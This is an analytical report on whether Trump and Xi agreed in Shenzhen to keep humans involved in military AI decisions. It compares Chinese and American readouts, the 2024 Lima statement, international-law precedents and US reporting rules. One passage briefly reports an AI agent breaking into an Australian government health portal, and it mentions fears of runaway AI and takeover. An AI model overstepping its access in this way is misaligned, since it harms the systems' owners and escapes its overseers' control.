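The commerce ministry and APEC texts matter least. Commerce ministries don't normally announce rules for the armed forces, although on the American side a Treasury Secretary did. APEC deals with trade and economic growth, and a text from its 21 economies would be an unlikely place to record a private point between two presidents. The Shenzhen Outlook may well mention AI, but if it leaves out military AI, that would be almost no evidence against Bessent's account.

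### Xi's sentence on human control

The sentence closest to Bessent's claim is in the Chinese readout. In it, Xi says that the two countries should guard against the risks of AI and ensure that it "always remains under human control". The Chinese embassy also published this appeal.

Xinhua attributes this sentence to Xi alone. It is a proposal, worded with "should" (应当 in the Chinese), and none of the three versions includes a response from Trump. It also concerns AI in general, not just military AI.

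Read literally, a rule that every AI system must always stay under human control covers military AI, including the software in an air-defence battery. On this reading, Xi had already said something in public that was broader than what Bessent reported, and stricter, because "control" requires more of the human than Bessent's "involved". But governments often endorse general principles without meaning to restrict their own weapons, and they would normally mention the armed forces in a promise about them.

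Xi may also have had in mind the danger of AI systems escaping human control. CCTV News' *中美AI “拐点”？* (2026), a long report that the Chinese state broadcaster published in early October, has one section on military AI and another on AI systems that overstep their limits. Its example of overstepping is the OpenAI agent that broke into an Australian government health portal in June. In the same report, Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and AI pioneer, says that no country wants AI to take over. People with this worry want to be sure they can stop a runaway system, which is a separate matter from who approves an air strike. Xi's phrase would suit either concern.

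The shorter English version has "safety risks" and the longer one has "security risks", which sounds more military. The Chinese word, 安全, means both, so the difference comes from the translators and is not evidence of what Xi had in mind.

In the Chinese text, the sentence on AI comes last in Xi's remarks, after Taiwan, trade, drugs, the return of illegal migrants, and online fraud. The English versions move Taiwan to the end, so the order was evidently not fixed, but the end of Xi's remarks is still an odd place for a new understanding about war.

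Xi had said much the same two months earlier. In Xinhua's *习近平同美国总统特朗普会谈* (2026), the Chinese readout of the 24 September White House talks, he called for humans to keep control of AI technology and for the two countries to work together to prevent its misuse. The November sentence therefore looks like a standing Chinese position, and it would probably have been in Xi's notes whether or not anyone planned to discuss weapons.

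One small difference between the two texts is that the November sentence contains "always" (始终) and the September one does not. Bessent's broadest wording also contains "always", which would fit the idea that he recast Xi's general appeal in military terms. But "always" is a common word, and Bessent could easily have added it himself.

### What the readout lists as agreed

Xinhua reports Trump's side of the conversation in a separate paragraph. He thanks his hosts, says that the United States does not support Taiwanese independence, and asks for more cooperation on farm products, energy and "super intelligence". Listed with farm products and energy, super intelligence seems to be presented as a business opportunity. If Trump also said anything about keeping humans in military decisions, Xinhua does not report it.

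In the Chinese readout from September, Trump still uses the ordinary Chinese term for artificial intelligence (人工智能), but in the November one he uses a literal translation of his own new name for it (超级智能). Someone in Beijing was paying attention to how he talked about the technology, so it is unlikely that the writers simply overlooked the subject of AI.

Towards the end, after reporting each president's remarks, the Chinese readout says that both sides regarded the meeting as positive and constructive and agreed to draw up an action plan for a "constructive relationship of strategic stability". This plan is the only agreement between the two sides in the readout.

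Xinhua's passage includes a result as modest as an agreement to write a plan. If Xi's staff believed that the presidents had just agreed on a rule for military AI, this passage was an obvious place to report it.

The plan's purpose is to carry out "the consensus reached by the two heads of state", a phrase broad enough to include an unwritten understanding. But Xi opened his remarks by recalling what he and Trump had established over the past few months in Beijing and Washington, and the phrase more likely refers to that than to something he had agreed a few minutes earlier.

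Like the Russian reports, the partial attendance list at the end of the Chinese text names no military officer.

### The declaration with Russia

The declaration is the only one of these documents that both concerns security and was approved jointly by Washington and Beijing. It is a joint statement as this report uses the term, and Russia is also a party to it.

Its text is short. After a preamble in which the three presidents commit themselves to "strategic stability and international security", it makes four numbered points:

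1. The three countries commit to reforming the United Nations so that it responds better to global challenges.
2. They plan to produce and supply more refined petroleum products.
3. They agree that the International Criminal Court and similar bodies must not abuse their jurisdiction, and they stress the immunity of state officials.
4. They reaffirm that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", and they promise a dialogue on nuclear risks and proliferation.

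Neither AI nor super intelligence appears anywhere in it. The press summaries were accurate on this, and EconoTimes lists the same four subjects.

The fourth point does not mention AI, though a sentence on it would have fit naturally there, since the danger people discuss most is a machine starting a nuclear war. Trump and Xi could have reused wording from the Lima statement, in which Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The declaration does not repeat this, and it contains nothing about who commands nuclear forces or how an order to use them is given.

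Russia's part in the declaration may explain the gap. Bessent described an understanding between Trump and Xi, who would have needed Putin's consent to include it in a three-party text. They also had little time, since the declaration was on the Chinese government's website by 19:14, a few hours after Trump and Xi had met. Diplomats usually negotiate such texts before the leaders arrive, so a point first raised that afternoon would have come late in the process.

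The nuclear paragraph lends Bessent's account a little support. He told CNBC that the presidents had also discussed limiting the growth of nuclear weapons, and the promised dialogue on nuclear risks suggests that he was describing a real conversation, although reducing risks is not the same as limiting numbers. But the paragraph also means that Trump and Xi could put a security issue in writing that day when they wanted to.

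China's Foreign Ministry gave its own account of the 90-minute three-way meeting. EconoTimes quotes one line from it that does not concern AI, in which Xi says that peace among major countries brings stability to the world.

### How much an omission proves

If a government's readout doesn't mention an understanding, that is evidence against it only if the government would probably have mentioned a real one. Governments don't try to include everything that was discussed in a readout, so an omission is weaker evidence than it would be in a record meant to be complete.

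Xinhua posted two English versions, 44 minutes apart. Only the later, longer one includes Trump's request for cooperation on farm products, energy and super intelligence. Anyone who read only the shorter one would think Trump had said nothing about AI. Trump also raised Iran and the Strait of Hormuz in his opening remarks. The Chinese text could cover them only in a line saying that the presidents exchanged views on international and regional issues. Both English versions omit that line.

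The September talks, two months before Shenzhen, are an even closer parallel because the Chinese readout omitted an agreement between the same two governments on the same technology. CCTV News later described the channel for AI incidents as one of the points of consensus from that summit, but Xinhua's readout of the talks on 24 September does not mention it. In that readout, Xi says only that the two sides can continue their dialogue on AI.

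The military point is missing too, but this could have an innocent explanation. The readout was online by 16:20, after a meeting of about an hour that afternoon, so Xinhua's writers probably worked largely from Xi's prepared remarks. They could easily have left out a short exchange that was not in his notes.

Beijing may also have preferred not to publish a promise about military decisions, because others could then ask which Chinese weapons it covers. Xi's general sentence about AI lets him favour human control without answering that question. His officials might consider the sentence sufficient, since military AI is a kind of AI.

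Or the two sides may be saving the point for a later text. At the White House on 20 November, Trump said that he and Xi had agreed to draw up AI safety rules together, the Russian state news agency Sputnik reported in *特朗普表示与习近平主席就制定人工智能领域的共同安全措施达成一致* (2026). If the rules are still to come, their absence from a readout from the day before would not be surprising.

The sceptical explanation is that there was no agreement to record, only Xi's usual appeal and a friendly reply from Trump. This fits the readout very well, because the appeal appears there under Xi's name and is not in the separate list of things both sides agreed to.

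The Chinese government also had a reason to publicize the understanding. It could have presented it as Trump coming round to Xi's position on human control, which is the sort of thing Chinese state media like to report. CCTV News had already covered a CNN report that American forces nearly boarded a merchant ship because a chatbot had misidentified its cargo, and an American promise to keep humans involved would have been a good follow-up. On the other hand, the promise would also have bound China, and state media would then have had to explain what the Chinese army was giving up.

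An example with invented numbers can show how much the omission should change a reader's view. Suppose that before reading the Chinese readout you thought there was a 40% chance that Trump and Xi made each other a firm promise, a 50% chance that they exchanged a few general words about military AI, and a 10% chance that the subject never came up. Suppose also that Xinhua would leave out a firm promise 30% of the time and general words 80% of the time. If the subject never came up, Xinhua would not mention it.

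Given that the point is missing from the written records, the chance of a firm promise falls to about 19%. The chance of a general exchange rises to about 65%, and the chance that the subject never came up rises to about 16%.

The result depends heavily on the 30% figure, and the September readout is a reason to set it higher. If it were 60%, the chance of a firm promise would fall only to about 32%. Xinhua's three texts should also count as one omission, since the same agency wrote them all about the same meeting. The declaration adds little evidence, because Russia's involvement and the timing would explain the gap even if Trump and Xi had made a firm promise.

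The September comparison supports Bessent's account less as time passes. The readout of 24 September omitted the incident channel, but by 5 October Chinese state media were describing it as agreed. Nine days after the Shenzhen meeting, Udinmwen's article still described the military arrangement as unexplained. If both governments wanted people to know about an agreement, there should have been some mention of it in Chinese by then.

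### The fact sheet and the texts still to come

The first American document to check is the White House fact sheet, posted at 10:39 a.m. Washington time on 20 November, after that day's "Squawk Box". Its title includes "Strengthens America's Security", so it would be a sensible place to mention an understanding on military AI.

If the fact sheet includes the point, then the claim that no written record contains it is false. The administration would have stated the understanding officially, in words that someone had presumably checked, and readers could compare them with Bessent's three versions. But the evidence that Xi agreed would still come only from the American side.

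The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), a fact sheet about China alone, went online late on 25 September, the day after the Washington talks. If it lists the other results of the trip but leaves out the understanding on military AI, that would weaken Bessent's account more than the Chinese omission does. The White House has no obvious reason to keep such a success quiet, and a cabinet member had just described it on television. The administration had also recently been publicising AI results, including Xi's supposed acceptance of a new name for AI. It would surely announce a limit on autonomous warfare too, unless its own officials were unsure that Xi had agreed to one.

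Two later texts could still include the point about military AI. A joint account of the AI dialogue planned for November would carry more weight than anything published on 19 or 20 November. The action plan is the better test, because the Chinese readout says both sides agreed to write it. The plan is supposed to put the presidents' agreements into practice, so if the finished version omits military AI, it will be hard to keep believing that the two sides were saving the point for later.

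## Earlier written commitments between the two governments

Twice before Shenzhen, the US and Chinese governments each published the same point about AI after their presidents met, first in Lima in November 2024 and then in Washington in September 2026. Those texts show the written record that an agreement between the two governments normally produces. A year before Lima, the press had also predicted a pledge on autonomous weapons, but the presidents never made one.

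### The pledge expected in 2023

Biden and Xi met at Woodside, California, on 15 November 2023. The Saturday before, Patrick, Magnier and Wang wrote in the South China Morning Post, a Hong Kong newspaper, that the presidents were "poised to pledge a ban". Two unnamed sources told them it would cover AI in autonomous weapons, such as drones, and in the control of nuclear warheads. Such a ban would have gone further than the human involvement in military decisions that Bessent described.

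Biden and Xi launched talks on AI risk and safety, according to Breaking Defense's *Biden launches AI risk and safety talks with China* (2023). Readly's *Artificial intelligence* (2023), a magazine report from the following week, says the two countries agreed that they needed to discuss the risks of advanced AI. The talks might later lead to limits on AI in nuclear command.

The prediction probably had some basis. Before the summit, Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, a think tank, told Breaking Defense that the White House was interested in engaging China on AI in nuclear command and control. The newspaper's sources may have mistaken American officials' hopes for something Xi had accepted. Bessent was better placed to know, because he attended the meeting and spoke after it, but he could have made the same mistake.

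### The year of talks before Lima

The two governments held their first talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, officials from the National Security Council and the State Department led the American side, and the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese side. One would expect officials like these to negotiate a rule about weapons.

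The Americans called the talks "candid and constructive" and the Chinese called them "in-depth, professional, and constructive", according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) judged the outcomes modest. In August 2024, Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, held two days of talks with Wang Yi in Beijing. The Chinese press release indicated that there would be a second round of AI talks, according to Geopolitechs' *China and the US agreed to hold the 2nd intergovernmental dialogue*.

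China had not yet committed itself in public. In the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024), a transcript of Sullivan's briefing in Lima, a reporter recalled that China had recently refused to sign a document from Seoul ruling out AI in nuclear launches, and asked what had changed. Sullivan said he could not speak for Beijing. When another reporter remarked that the two sides had obviously negotiated the point in advance, Sullivan replied, "We did not have this agreement at Woodside," and added that they had it now.

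In 2023, Breaking Defense quoted someone who thought that "even the craziest dictator can probably agree" to keep AI from controlling nuclear weapons. The two governments still took a year to produce one sentence about it. The understanding Bessent described covers far more military activity, and neither government has published evidence that officials negotiated its wording beforehand. It is hard to believe that Trump and Xi settled a firm commitment in about an hour.

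### The wording of the Lima statement

The American text, the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (16 November 2024), has three sentences on AI. The two leaders affirm the need to address the risks of AI systems and to improve safety and international cooperation. They also affirm "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Finally, they stress that the two countries should consider the risks of military AI carefully and develop it "in a prudent and responsible manner".

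An official Chinese summary echoed the nuclear point, according to a Reuters report in Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper. Both governments therefore put the point on record, though their wording may have differed. The United States Institute of Peace (USIP) described this as China's first such statement.

Sullivan told reporters that the readout would present the nuclear point as an agreement. In the readout, the leaders "affirmed" a need, which is weaker than promising to do something. Officials often call a shared statement an agreement, so Sullivan wasn't misleading anyone, and Bessent may have used "agreed" just as loosely. But readers can check Sullivan's words against a text that both governments published in some form, and no such text exists for Bessent's.

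The nuclear sentence covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, so AI could still detect incoming missiles or draw up options for a president as long as a person controlled the choice. The third sentence also covers conventional forces, but its only standard is care, and either government could say that any weapon it wanted to build was prudent and responsible.

Neither president offered the other a way to check compliance, and the readout contains no inspections, exchange of technical information or procedure for raising a suspected breach. Verification would be difficult anyway, because governments closely guard the software in their nuclear command systems. Sullivan said he saw no imminent risk of anyone handing control of nuclear weapons to AI, so both sides could affirm the principle without changing what they did. The lack of checks would matter more for Bessent's version, which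 covers operations where armed forces already use AI and commanders have more to gain from leaving people out.

### How analysts judged Lima, and what came of it

Nover called the statement "a big victory" for Biden in *China says no to AI-powered nukes*. Both countries remained sceptical of a general ban on "killer robots", according to heise's *USA and China*. Digital Watch's *Biden and Xi reach agreement to restrict AI in nuclear weapons decisions* cites Reuters for the view that the statement might not lead to further talks or action. It adds that Washington had long held that AI should assist people in decisions about nuclear weapons, not replace them. The United States was therefore restating its own policy and gained China's endorsement of it.

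Sullivan defended the statement in modest terms, saying, "You need to start somewhere." He said the long-term danger was that two nuclear powers with advanced AI might be unable to agree on anything in either field. He answered "No, obviously not" when a reporter asked whether he had any assurance that Trump would implement the agreement.

The Geneva channel ended with the change of administration, as did the State Department post whose holder had helped to lead it, according to Asia Society. The Lima sentence remained on record, and Asia Society still called it the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries when it wrote about the dialogue planned for 2026, but the officials who might have built on it had left. An understanding that exists only in what Trump and Xi said to each other would be even easier to lose, because a new administration would have no written text to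 consult.

### The Beijing meeting of May 2026

On 19 May, four days after Trump's visit to Beijing ended, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said the two presidents had "constructive exchanges" on AI and had agreed to a dialogue between their governments, according to the Chinese government's website, gov.cn. The reported statement does not mention weapons or human control.

Guo was answering a question at a daily press briefing. China could have confirmed the Shenzhen understanding the same way, several days late and only because a reporter asked.

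The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* shows that Bessent, too, was talking in May about advanced commercial systems such as Anthropic's Mythos rather than weapons. He said the United States would put "U.S. best practices, U.S. values" into the guardrails and then roll them out to the world. Beijing was unlikely to accept guardrails on those terms, so he may already have been too optimistic about what China would agree to.

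### The September fact sheet and the Chinese list

Bessent proposed an alert system for AI incidents when he met Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the two sides did not discuss chip export controls and that Beijing had not yet said whether it accepted the proposal. China's commerce ministry later described the AI discussion in that round as the first under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Security officials and diplomats had led the talks in Geneva, but AI now came up in meetings meant to settle tariffs.

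The White House published its fact sheet on Xi's visit late on 25 September. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, quotes the main passage, in which the two countries establish a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI" (super intelligence). The next exchange was due by November. The governments also agreed on a communication channel for SI incidents, but the White House did not define what counts as an incident.

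China published its own list the next day. The seventh of the eight points in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) is a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI", with the next exchange in November and a channel for AI incidents. The two lists are so similar that officials must have worked from common wording, although Xinhua's list uses "AI" where the White House list uses "SI".

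The Chinese list makes it harder to excuse Beijing's silence after Shenzhen about the understanding. Xinhua's readout of the September talks omitted the incident channel, but China's list included it two days later, along with items as minor as the lease of two giant pandas to Zoo Atlanta. If Beijing published a similar list for Shenzhen, an understanding on military AI ought to be in it. However, Shenzhen was a short meeting on the sidelines of the APEC summit, not a state visit, so there may have been no list.

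After listing the eight points, Xinhua reports that the two militaries agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention as soon as possible. CBS News reported that both governments had announced they would speed up this work. A memorandum between the armed forces would be a better place for a rule on military AI than a trade negotiator's television interview. In September, though, the governments put AI in the seventh point and the militaries in a separate paragraph.

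At the White House, Xi said that the two countries should ensure that AI's development "is always under human control", according to *US, China agree on AI incident channel amid push for 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). China's list of agreed points does not include this appeal, and neither Stan nor Berkowitz reports it from the American fact sheet. In September, at least, the governments did not record Xi's general call for human control as a joint position.

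### The incident channel in November

The governments had left the channel's working details for later. Bessent said in September that officials would discuss communications protocols at their next meeting, in Shenzhen. On 12 November, EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) still described the channel as under development.

Five days later, the public still did not know who would staff the channel, what would count as a reportable incident or what either side should do after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The governments also had not announced a separate date for the November exchange. The channel was almost certainly not working when Trump and Xi met on 19 November, and there seem to be no later reports of it operating.

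Even a working channel might not help with incidents involving weapons. Bessent described it as a way to give prompt notice of a serious incident involving a country's own models. That could include a commercial model that broke into a foreign hospital's computers, but it is unclear whether it would include a military drone that attacked a ship without an order. In a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article summarised by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche argued that without shared criteria for alerts and responses, one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

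Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, recommend a standing body modelled partly on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which the two countries' armed forces discuss safety at sea. They argue that such talks last when meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides see some value in attending. The AI dialogue has no announced timetable beyond its next exchange, and its scope, "risks and benefits", is extremely broad.

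In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models. He also hoped they would use the dialogue to exchange best practices for "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology", according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), which reprints a Straits Times report. EconoTimes noted that China's public summary of the dialogue included neither topic.

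This speech makes it more likely that human control came up in Shenzhen, because the subject was already on the American agenda. It also means Bessent arrived hoping to hear something about it, so he could have taken Xi's standing appeal for human control as agreement.

### Lima, Washington and Shenzhen compared

| | Lima, November 2024 | Washington, September 2026 | Shenzhen, November 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
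| Subject | The decision to use nuclear weapons, plus general care with military AI | Risks and benefits of AI, and AI incidents | Military decisions, above all the launch of major operations |
| Words used | The leaders "affirmed the need" for "human control" | The governments will "exchange views" and set up a channel | The presidents "agreed" that humans should be "involved" |
| Who recorded it | The White House and the Chinese government | The White House and Xinhua | Bessent, on television |
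| Did both sides record it? | Yes | Yes, under different names | No Chinese record known; White House fact sheet not checked |
| Means of checking | None | None; each side would report its own incidents | None mentioned |

Bessent's version covers more than Lima. Lima's sentence on nuclear weapons does not apply to a missile attack on an airfield or the start of a naval blockade, because neither involves a decision to use nuclear weapons. Lima's sentence on military AI applies to both, but it requires only prudence. If Bessent is right, Trump and Xi replaced that with a more definite requirement that a person have a part in launching any major operation.

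The Shenzhen wording is weaker, however, because an officer can be "involved" in an attack without controlling it. A nuclear strike is surely a major military operation, so both the Lima statement and the Shenzhen understanding would cover it, and the Lima statement sets the stricter standard. Nothing Bessent said suggests that the presidents meant to replace the Lima statement. Treating the Shenzhen understanding as an update to it would loosen the rule for nuclear weapons and extend a looser rule to other weapons.

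The written record from Shenzhen is also weaker than the one from Lima, but that would be easy to fix. After Lima, each government published a summary that included the point, and neither had to sign a treaty or open its command systems to inspectors. Trump and Xi could do the same in Miami with one sentence, if they agree on what it should say.

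## Whether an unwritten understanding binds either country

A sentence published in Miami would make the understanding easier to prove, but not necessarily binding. Governments write down many promises they don't regard as law, and courts have occasionally held a government to an official's spoken promise.

A state that breaks a legal commitment violates international law, so the other state can demand that it stop and may be able to retaliate in ways that would otherwise be illegal. If the commitment is only political, the state that breaks it loses trust, but the other has no legal claim. The Lima statement, in which two presidents affirmed a need, reads as a political commitment even though both governments published it.

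### What the law of treaties leaves open

The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties is the main international code on agreements between states. Article 2 defines a treaty as an agreement "in written form and governed by international law" (text from the Latvian legal site Likumi.lv). If Trump and Xi only talked, they did not make a treaty in this sense.

The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties does not cover unwritten agreements, but under Article 3 this does not affect "the legal force of such agreements", according to the copy published by UNHCR, the UN refugee agency. Whether they are binding depends on customary law, the rules that states follow because they accept them as law. The United States has signed the Convention but not ratified it, which matters little here because customary law governs unwritten agreements either way.

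### Norway's promise about Greenland

The best-known case on spoken promises began in July 1919, when the Paris Peace Conference was about to consider Spitsbergen, an Arctic archipelago that Norway wanted. Denmark's envoy told the Norwegian foreign minister, Nils Claus Ihlen, that Denmark would not oppose Norway's wishes there and was confident Norway would make no difficulties about Danish sovereignty over the whole of Greenland. Ihlen said his government would consider it. Eight days later he told the envoy that Norway "would not make any difficulties in the settlement of this question", and he made a note of his answer.

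Danish rule would have closed eastern Greenland to Norwegian hunters and fishermen, so in 1921 Norway refused to confirm Ihlen's promise in writing. Denmark decided to rely on his oral promise. Ten years later Norway declared that it was occupying part of the east coast, and the dispute went to the Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of the International Court of Justice (ICJ).

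In 1933 the court ruled for Denmark by twelve votes to two, partly on other grounds. According to the judgment, which the case-law database WorldCourts reproduces, it was "beyond all dispute" that Ihlen's reply bound Norway, because he was the foreign minister, spoke for his government, and was answering another state's diplomat on a question "falling within his province". The judges rejected Denmark's argument that the reply itself recognised Danish sovereignty, since Ihlen had spoken only of what Norway would do in future. But he had promised that Norway would not obstruct Denmark, and occupying the territory broke that promise.

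Ihlen's words were no more precise than Bessent's, so loose wording alone does not rule out a binding promise. Ihlen's meaning was clear because he was answering a specific request from the Danish envoy, and he had taken eight days to reply. Both men recorded the answer, in slightly different words. The envoy's version mentions Danish plans for sovereignty over all of Greenland, while Ihlen's refers only to "this question", but nobody denied that Ihlen had given the answer.

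Xi's general appeal for human control of AI is the closest thing to a request in Shenzhen. Neither government has published a reply from Trump that would allow a comparison with Ihlen's.

### France's promise to stop testing

In the second case, the promise was a series of public statements. Australia and New Zealand each sued France at the ICJ in 1973 over its atmospheric nuclear tests in the South Pacific. France did not appear before the court. In the summer and autumn of 1974, French officials said several times that the current tests would be the last above ground.

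The ICJ (1974) listed France's statements in order. The president's office issued a communiqué in June, and in July the president told a press conference that this round of atmospheric tests would be the last. In August the defence minister said in a television interview that the government had done its best to ensure this. In September the foreign minister told the UN General Assembly that France was ready to test underground. In October the defence minister said twice that there would be no atmospheric tests in 1975. When someone pointed it out, he agreed that he had omitted the hedge "in the normal course of events", which an earlier French note had included.

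In *Nuclear Tests (Australia v. France)* (1974), the ICJ held that a state can bind itself by a public declaration if it intends to be bound, even if no other state replies. "Whether a statement is made orally or in writing makes no essential difference," the judges wrote. They found that France's public statements bound it to stop atmospheric nuclear tests, although Australia's attorney-general thought the statements he had seen still left France free to test. The judges gave most weight to the French president's words and treated his ministers' statements as part of the same whole, because the ministers were acting under his authority.

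The judgment may make it look easier to bind a state than it is. As the journal article *Word Made Law* points out, the court chose not to address whether the tests were illegal. Finding that France had promised to stop testing let the judges end the case without answering that question, which gave them a reason to find a promise.

In 1986, a panel of the same court reached the opposite conclusion in a border dispute between Burkina Faso and Mali. Mali's president had told a news agency that his government would accept a mediation commission's decision even if it put the border through his capital. The panel held that this statement did not bind Mali, because the two countries could have made a formal agreement if they had wanted one. Trump and Xi arguably could have made one too, since they approved a written declaration with Putin on the day they met.

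### Who spoke, what they intended and what they promised

These cases depend on whether the speaker had authority, whether the state intended to be bound, and whether the promise was clear. The International Law Commission (2006), a UN body of legal experts, included all three criteria in its guiding principles on declarations by a single state. The criteria are also a useful guide to two-sided promises, and lawyers still disagree about whether Ihlen's promise was one-sided or part of an agreement.

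Under the Commission's principles, heads of state, heads of government and foreign ministers can bind their countries by virtue of their office. Trump and Xi are both heads of state, so either could have made a binding promise in conversation.

Under the principles, other officials, such as Bessent, may be able to bind a state within their own field, but a Treasury Secretary's field does not normally include the conduct of war. Bessent was also reporting a promise rather than making one. His interview is evidence of what the presidents said, but it does not create a new agreement if his account is wrong.

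Bessent's interview probably does not count as an American promise, although the French defence minister's counted as a French one. The French minister was responsible for defence and was repeating what his president had already said in public. In the reported remarks, Trump has not made Bessent's point himself. Even if the interview did bind the United States, it could not bind China, because under the Commission's principles one state's declaration creates obligations for another only if the other has clearly accepted them.

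China has so far been silent about a television interview for only two weeks, which does not amount to acceptance. The Commission notes that silence can bind a state in certain situations, when others reasonably rely on it. If American forces spent years reorganising around the understanding, and Beijing knew this and said nothing, China might find it harder to deny that it had agreed.

The case for a binding promise is that both presidents had the authority to make one and international law does not require them to write it down. Bessent said that they "agreed". At least one part of what he described is also clear enough to apply, because if an AI system launched a war without anyone's approval, nobody could say that a human had been involved. France was bound by its promise to stop nuclear testing, although it had never accepted that the law required it to stop.

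The case for a political commitment is stronger. In the sentences Lawder and Chiacu quote, Bessent said only that humans "should" be involved. The ICJ said in 1974 that when states limit their own freedom of action, "a restrictive interpretation is called for". That caution matters even more for a rule about when a country may use force, and "major" and "involved" are easy to read narrowly. Trump said that he and Xi had not gone into definitions. Nothing in the written records shows that either president thought he was taking on a legal duty, and both court cases depended on intention.

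Even a formal statement may not be binding. In April 1995 the five permanent members of the UN Security Council gave assurances about nuclear weapons to states without them. Those states doubted that the assurances were binding, and the Commission concluded that the text justified their doubts. Diplomats had prepared that text for an international conference, so an unrecorded remark in an hour-long meeting has a much weaker claim to be binding.

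A court is also unlikely to rule on whether the understanding is binding. Neither the United States nor China accepts the general jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice, so it could hear a dispute over the understanding only if both countries agreed or a treaty gave it jurisdiction. In practice, each government would decide for itself whether the other had violated the understanding.

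### What American law would require

The Case–Zablocki Act, first passed in 1972, is meant to keep Congress informed of what the executive branch has agreed with foreign governments. Its current text, *United States international agreements and non-binding instruments; transparency provisions* in the U.S. Code, requires the Secretary of State to send new agreements to congressional leaders and the two foreign affairs committees every month. It also requires the government to put the substance of any oral international agreement in writing.

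Under the Act, an "international agreement" is a binding one. The State Department's regulations, in the eCFR's *Coordination, Reporting and Publication of International Agreements* (2023), set out the criteria. The parties must be states or similar bodies, at least two of them must take on commitments, and they must intend to be legally bound. The matter must be significant, and the terms must be specific enough to judge whether the parties have kept them. The regulations cite a promise to "help develop a more viable world economic system" as too vague.

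The understanding meets the tests for parties and significance. Its terms may not be specific enough, and the two governments probably did not intend it to be binding. The regulations describe the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, in which European and North American governments made commitments on borders and human rights, as a document with political or moral weight that was not meant to be binding.

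Officials may still have to write the understanding down. If a question arises about whether an oral arrangement is an international agreement, the regulations require a written version, and the State Department's lawyers then decide. So the government might have to produce a text even to establish that the understanding isn't binding. However, the regulations don't specify who must raise the question, so officials can avoid it by not raising it.

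Since September 2023 the Act has also covered some political commitments, which it calls "qualifying non-binding instruments". An instrument qualifies if it could reasonably be expected to have a significant effect on American foreign policy, or if the chair or senior minority member of either foreign affairs committee has asked about it in writing. The State Department explained in the Federal Register (2023) that the negotiating agency makes the first judgment about an instrument's significance. This procedure works for a memorandum between two ministries, but a conversation between presidents has no obvious negotiating agency.

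The rules on political commitments contain no equivalent of the duty to write down oral agreements. The Act also excludes any non-binding instrument that takes effect or is carried out under authorities the Defense Department relies on. A rule about who approves military operations would probably fall under this exclusion, even though a Treasury Secretary announced it, because the armed forces would have to carry it out. The exclusion would apply even if a committee chair made a written request.

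The deadlines below assume that the presidents concluded the understanding on 19 November and that it took effect at once.

| How the government classifies it | Duty to write it down | Report to Congress | Publication by the State Department |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Binding oral agreement | Yes | By 31 December 2026 | By 19 March 2027, unless exempt |
| Qualifying non-binding instrument | None stated | By 31 December 2026 | By 19 March 2027, unless exempt |
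| Non-binding instrument under Defense Department authority | None stated | None under the Act | None under the Act |

In the first two cases, the agency responsible would have had to send the text to the State Department within 15 days, by 4 December. That step is internal, so the public would not see it.

The State Department does not have to publish classified texts or agreements that "address military operations", and the understanding would almost certainly be exempt as the latter. Congress would still receive it, in a classified annex if necessary. Under the regulations, the department will also provide unpublished, unclassified texts to anyone who asks, so a reporter could request this one if it is unclassified.

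None of the press reports on the understanding mentions a filing. The State Department's website still needs to be checked, but finding no filing there would prove little, since the deadline is more than three months away and the exemption might apply. A report to Congress would be more informative, because it would show that the government thought there was something to report. Under the regulations, failing to follow them does not affect whether an agreement is valid, so missing a deadline would not cancel the understanding.

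### Why governments make promises that don't bind them

A president can make a political commitment quickly, without the Senate's consent or years of negotiation over inspections. He can also drop it without breaking the law, which makes him more willing to make one. This flexibility suits military AI because neither government knows what its weapons will be able to do in five years.

Such promises can achieve a lot. In September 1991, a month after a failed coup in Moscow, President George H. W. Bush announced on television that the United States would withdraw its short-range nuclear weapons from ground forces around the world and from surface ships and attack submarines. A treaty would have taken years, and Bush feared that the Soviet Union would lose control of its warheads before then. Mikhail Gorbachev answered with similar measures eight days later. These pledges, known as the Presidential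 Nuclear Initiatives, took thousands of weapons out of service without a treaty. Compliance seemed good but incomplete. American officials later said that Russia had not finished eliminating the warheads of its ground forces, but without inspections they could not verify this.

Bush and Gorbachev each had their own reasons to get rid of tactical nuclear weapons, and each publicly named the types he would withdraw. Bessent's account is less specific. Keeping a human involved also has a military disadvantage that withdrawing unwanted artillery shells did not.

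Washington and Beijing have made this kind of promise before. In September 2015, Barack Obama and Xi said that neither government would steal trade secrets through computer networks to help its own companies. Security firms saw fewer such intrusions from China over the following year, but by 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking the promise. Both governments had published the 2015 promise, so they had the same wording to refer to in that dispute.

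## What the words would change in military practice

A promise that no court can enforce still matters if it changes how an army behaves. How much military practice would have to change depends on which of Bessent's three wordings is closest to what Trump and Xi agreed.

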